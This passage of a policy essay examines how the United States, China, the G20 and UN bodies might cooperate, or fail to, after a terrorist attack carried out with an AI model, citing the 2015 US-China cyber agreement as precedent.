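Zheng also thinks that an agreement between two countries would be too narrow, because attackers could turn to the least regulated systems elsewhere. He recommends that Washington and Beijing first agree on "red lines" and then promote them at the UN. His plan suits that problem, but it would take years, and the two governments have not yet publicly agreed on the red lines.

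### Why the talks may produce little

A government that is ahead in AI has reason to be careful in such talks, because giving a rival a useful warning about a dangerous model may require revealing what the model can do. A shared rule could also slow American companies more than Chinese ones if China enforced it less strictly. EconoTimes reports that Chan suggested starting with technical information that gives away no sensitive details, but acknowledged that distrust could hinder even this. Such caution would protect American secrets, but the two sides might then never practise exchanging what they would need after an attack, such as a user's conversations or the results of dangerous-capability tests.

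American analysts disagree about how much to seek from China on AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the former official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit America's own capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects including biosecurity and the use of AI by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think both expect too much. They want specialists from the two countries to meet regularly without bargaining, with each country doing what it considers wise and telling the other. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, since neither president made his restraint depend on the other's.

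Such exchanges could still build the trust that the safeguards game depends on. But they would not help if China expected the disadvantages of strict controls to outweigh the benefits, because MacCarthy and Schonander rule out offering China anything in return.

They also want to keep chip export controls out of the talks, and McGuire agrees, but neither government has announced that it will do this. In practice the two subjects have been hard to separate. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents held hands and hugged briefly but did not end the dispute over chips.

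Bessent is the main American advocate of the dialogue, but in the interview announcing the military agreement he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He saw no contradiction between the two positions, and there may be none while nothing has gone wrong. After a mass killing carried out with a Chinese model, however, his argument would support tighter controls on China more readily than a joint inquiry.

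Chinese commentators are suspicious too. According to Asia Times (2026), some said that Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The new chip restrictions two months later are unlikely to have reassured them.

### Other governments and the United Nations

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always control AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the right members for this, including the United States, China, Russia and India, but it decides by consensus and its declarations are not binding. The promise to disclose incidents would matter most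 after an attack, if governments agreed to disclose them to each other and not only to their own regulators.

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi made a similar proposal at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, which the United States boycotted. He suggested a global compact on AI that would include a ban on its use in crime and terrorism, but his proposal did not settle who would investigate or what a country must hand over. India would probably support strong language against the attackers, as it has in its disputes with Pakistan.

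The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on the technology without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments to discuss it. All 193 member states were invited to the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026, and the panel produced its first report for that session, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). Zheng wants both bodies to take up misuse by non-state actors.

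After an attack, the panel could give governments a common account of what AI models can do for an amateur. It could not establish who was responsible, and its mandate leaves out military uses of AI. The United States was one of only two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so Washington might dismiss its findings.

Russia has said less about this subject than China. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for the first talks among the three leaders, which covered nuclear arms and Ukraine, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). The AP thought the meeting might prove a turning point or "a quickly forgotten photo op". It at least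 showed that the three leaders can meet while Russia is at war.

Developing countries mostly want access to AI and help in using it safely. Qi notes that small groups with AI could do disproportionate damage where police and regulators are weak, so these countries have as much reason as rich ones to fear an attack. But many depend on cheap foreign models. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If the United States responded to an attack by asking developing countries to give up Chinese open-weight models, it would have to offer affordable replacements.

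Governments find it easier to agree on general language. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. The Security Council's September 2026 statement on terrorism was similarly unanimous and non-binding. Such agreement is weak evidence of how a government would treat a request that required it to give something up.

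### What these promises predict

The best guide is probably an agreement the United States and China made in September 2015. Presidents Obama and Xi promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and set up regular talks on cybercrime, with a hotline for cases that stalled. The 2026 statements are weaker as written because they contain no promise to answer requests.

The 2015 talks also show how a government can use cooperation to offer its own account of an attack. Hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, and American officials suspected the Chinese state. That December, China's state news agency reported that an investigation had found that criminals were behind the theft. China had reportedly arrested some people, but the Americans could not tell whether they were the culprits. After an AI-enabled attack,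 Beijing might again announce arrests without providing evidence of who was responsible. The two governments last held the cybercrime talks in 2017, in a new form under Trump.

A communication channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This may make another refusal less likely, but a memorandum cannot force either side to answer a call.

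| What the attacked country might want | What the United States and China had announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone to call | An incident channel, with no published staff or threshold |
| Company records, computer logs and pathogen samples | Nothing new, though an agreement from 2000 covers legal help in criminal cases |
| A joint investigation | Nothing |
| Limits on models like the one the attackers used | Minimal guardrails, which the leaders had not defined |
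| No sanctions or force until the evidence is in | Nothing, though by Bessent's account humans must be involved in any major military operation |

The arrangement in the first row is useful because officials who have met before can ask an awkward question without making it a public accusation, which might prevent a serious mistake in the first days. The issues in the other rows matter more over the following year, and on those the leaders' warm words are poor evidence of what they would do. Birkland's finding about ready-made proposals also favours the American chip controls, which already have licensing rules and officials to enforce them, over the incident channel, which has one sentence in each government's summary.

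An attack could still change Trump's view of regulation, which seems to depend more on his own judgement than on settled doctrine. He had already accepted the idea of guardrails between September and November. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Naming the people who will run the channel and agreeing that it covers attacks by non-state actors would be a small step, but more useful in a crisis than another statement about human control.
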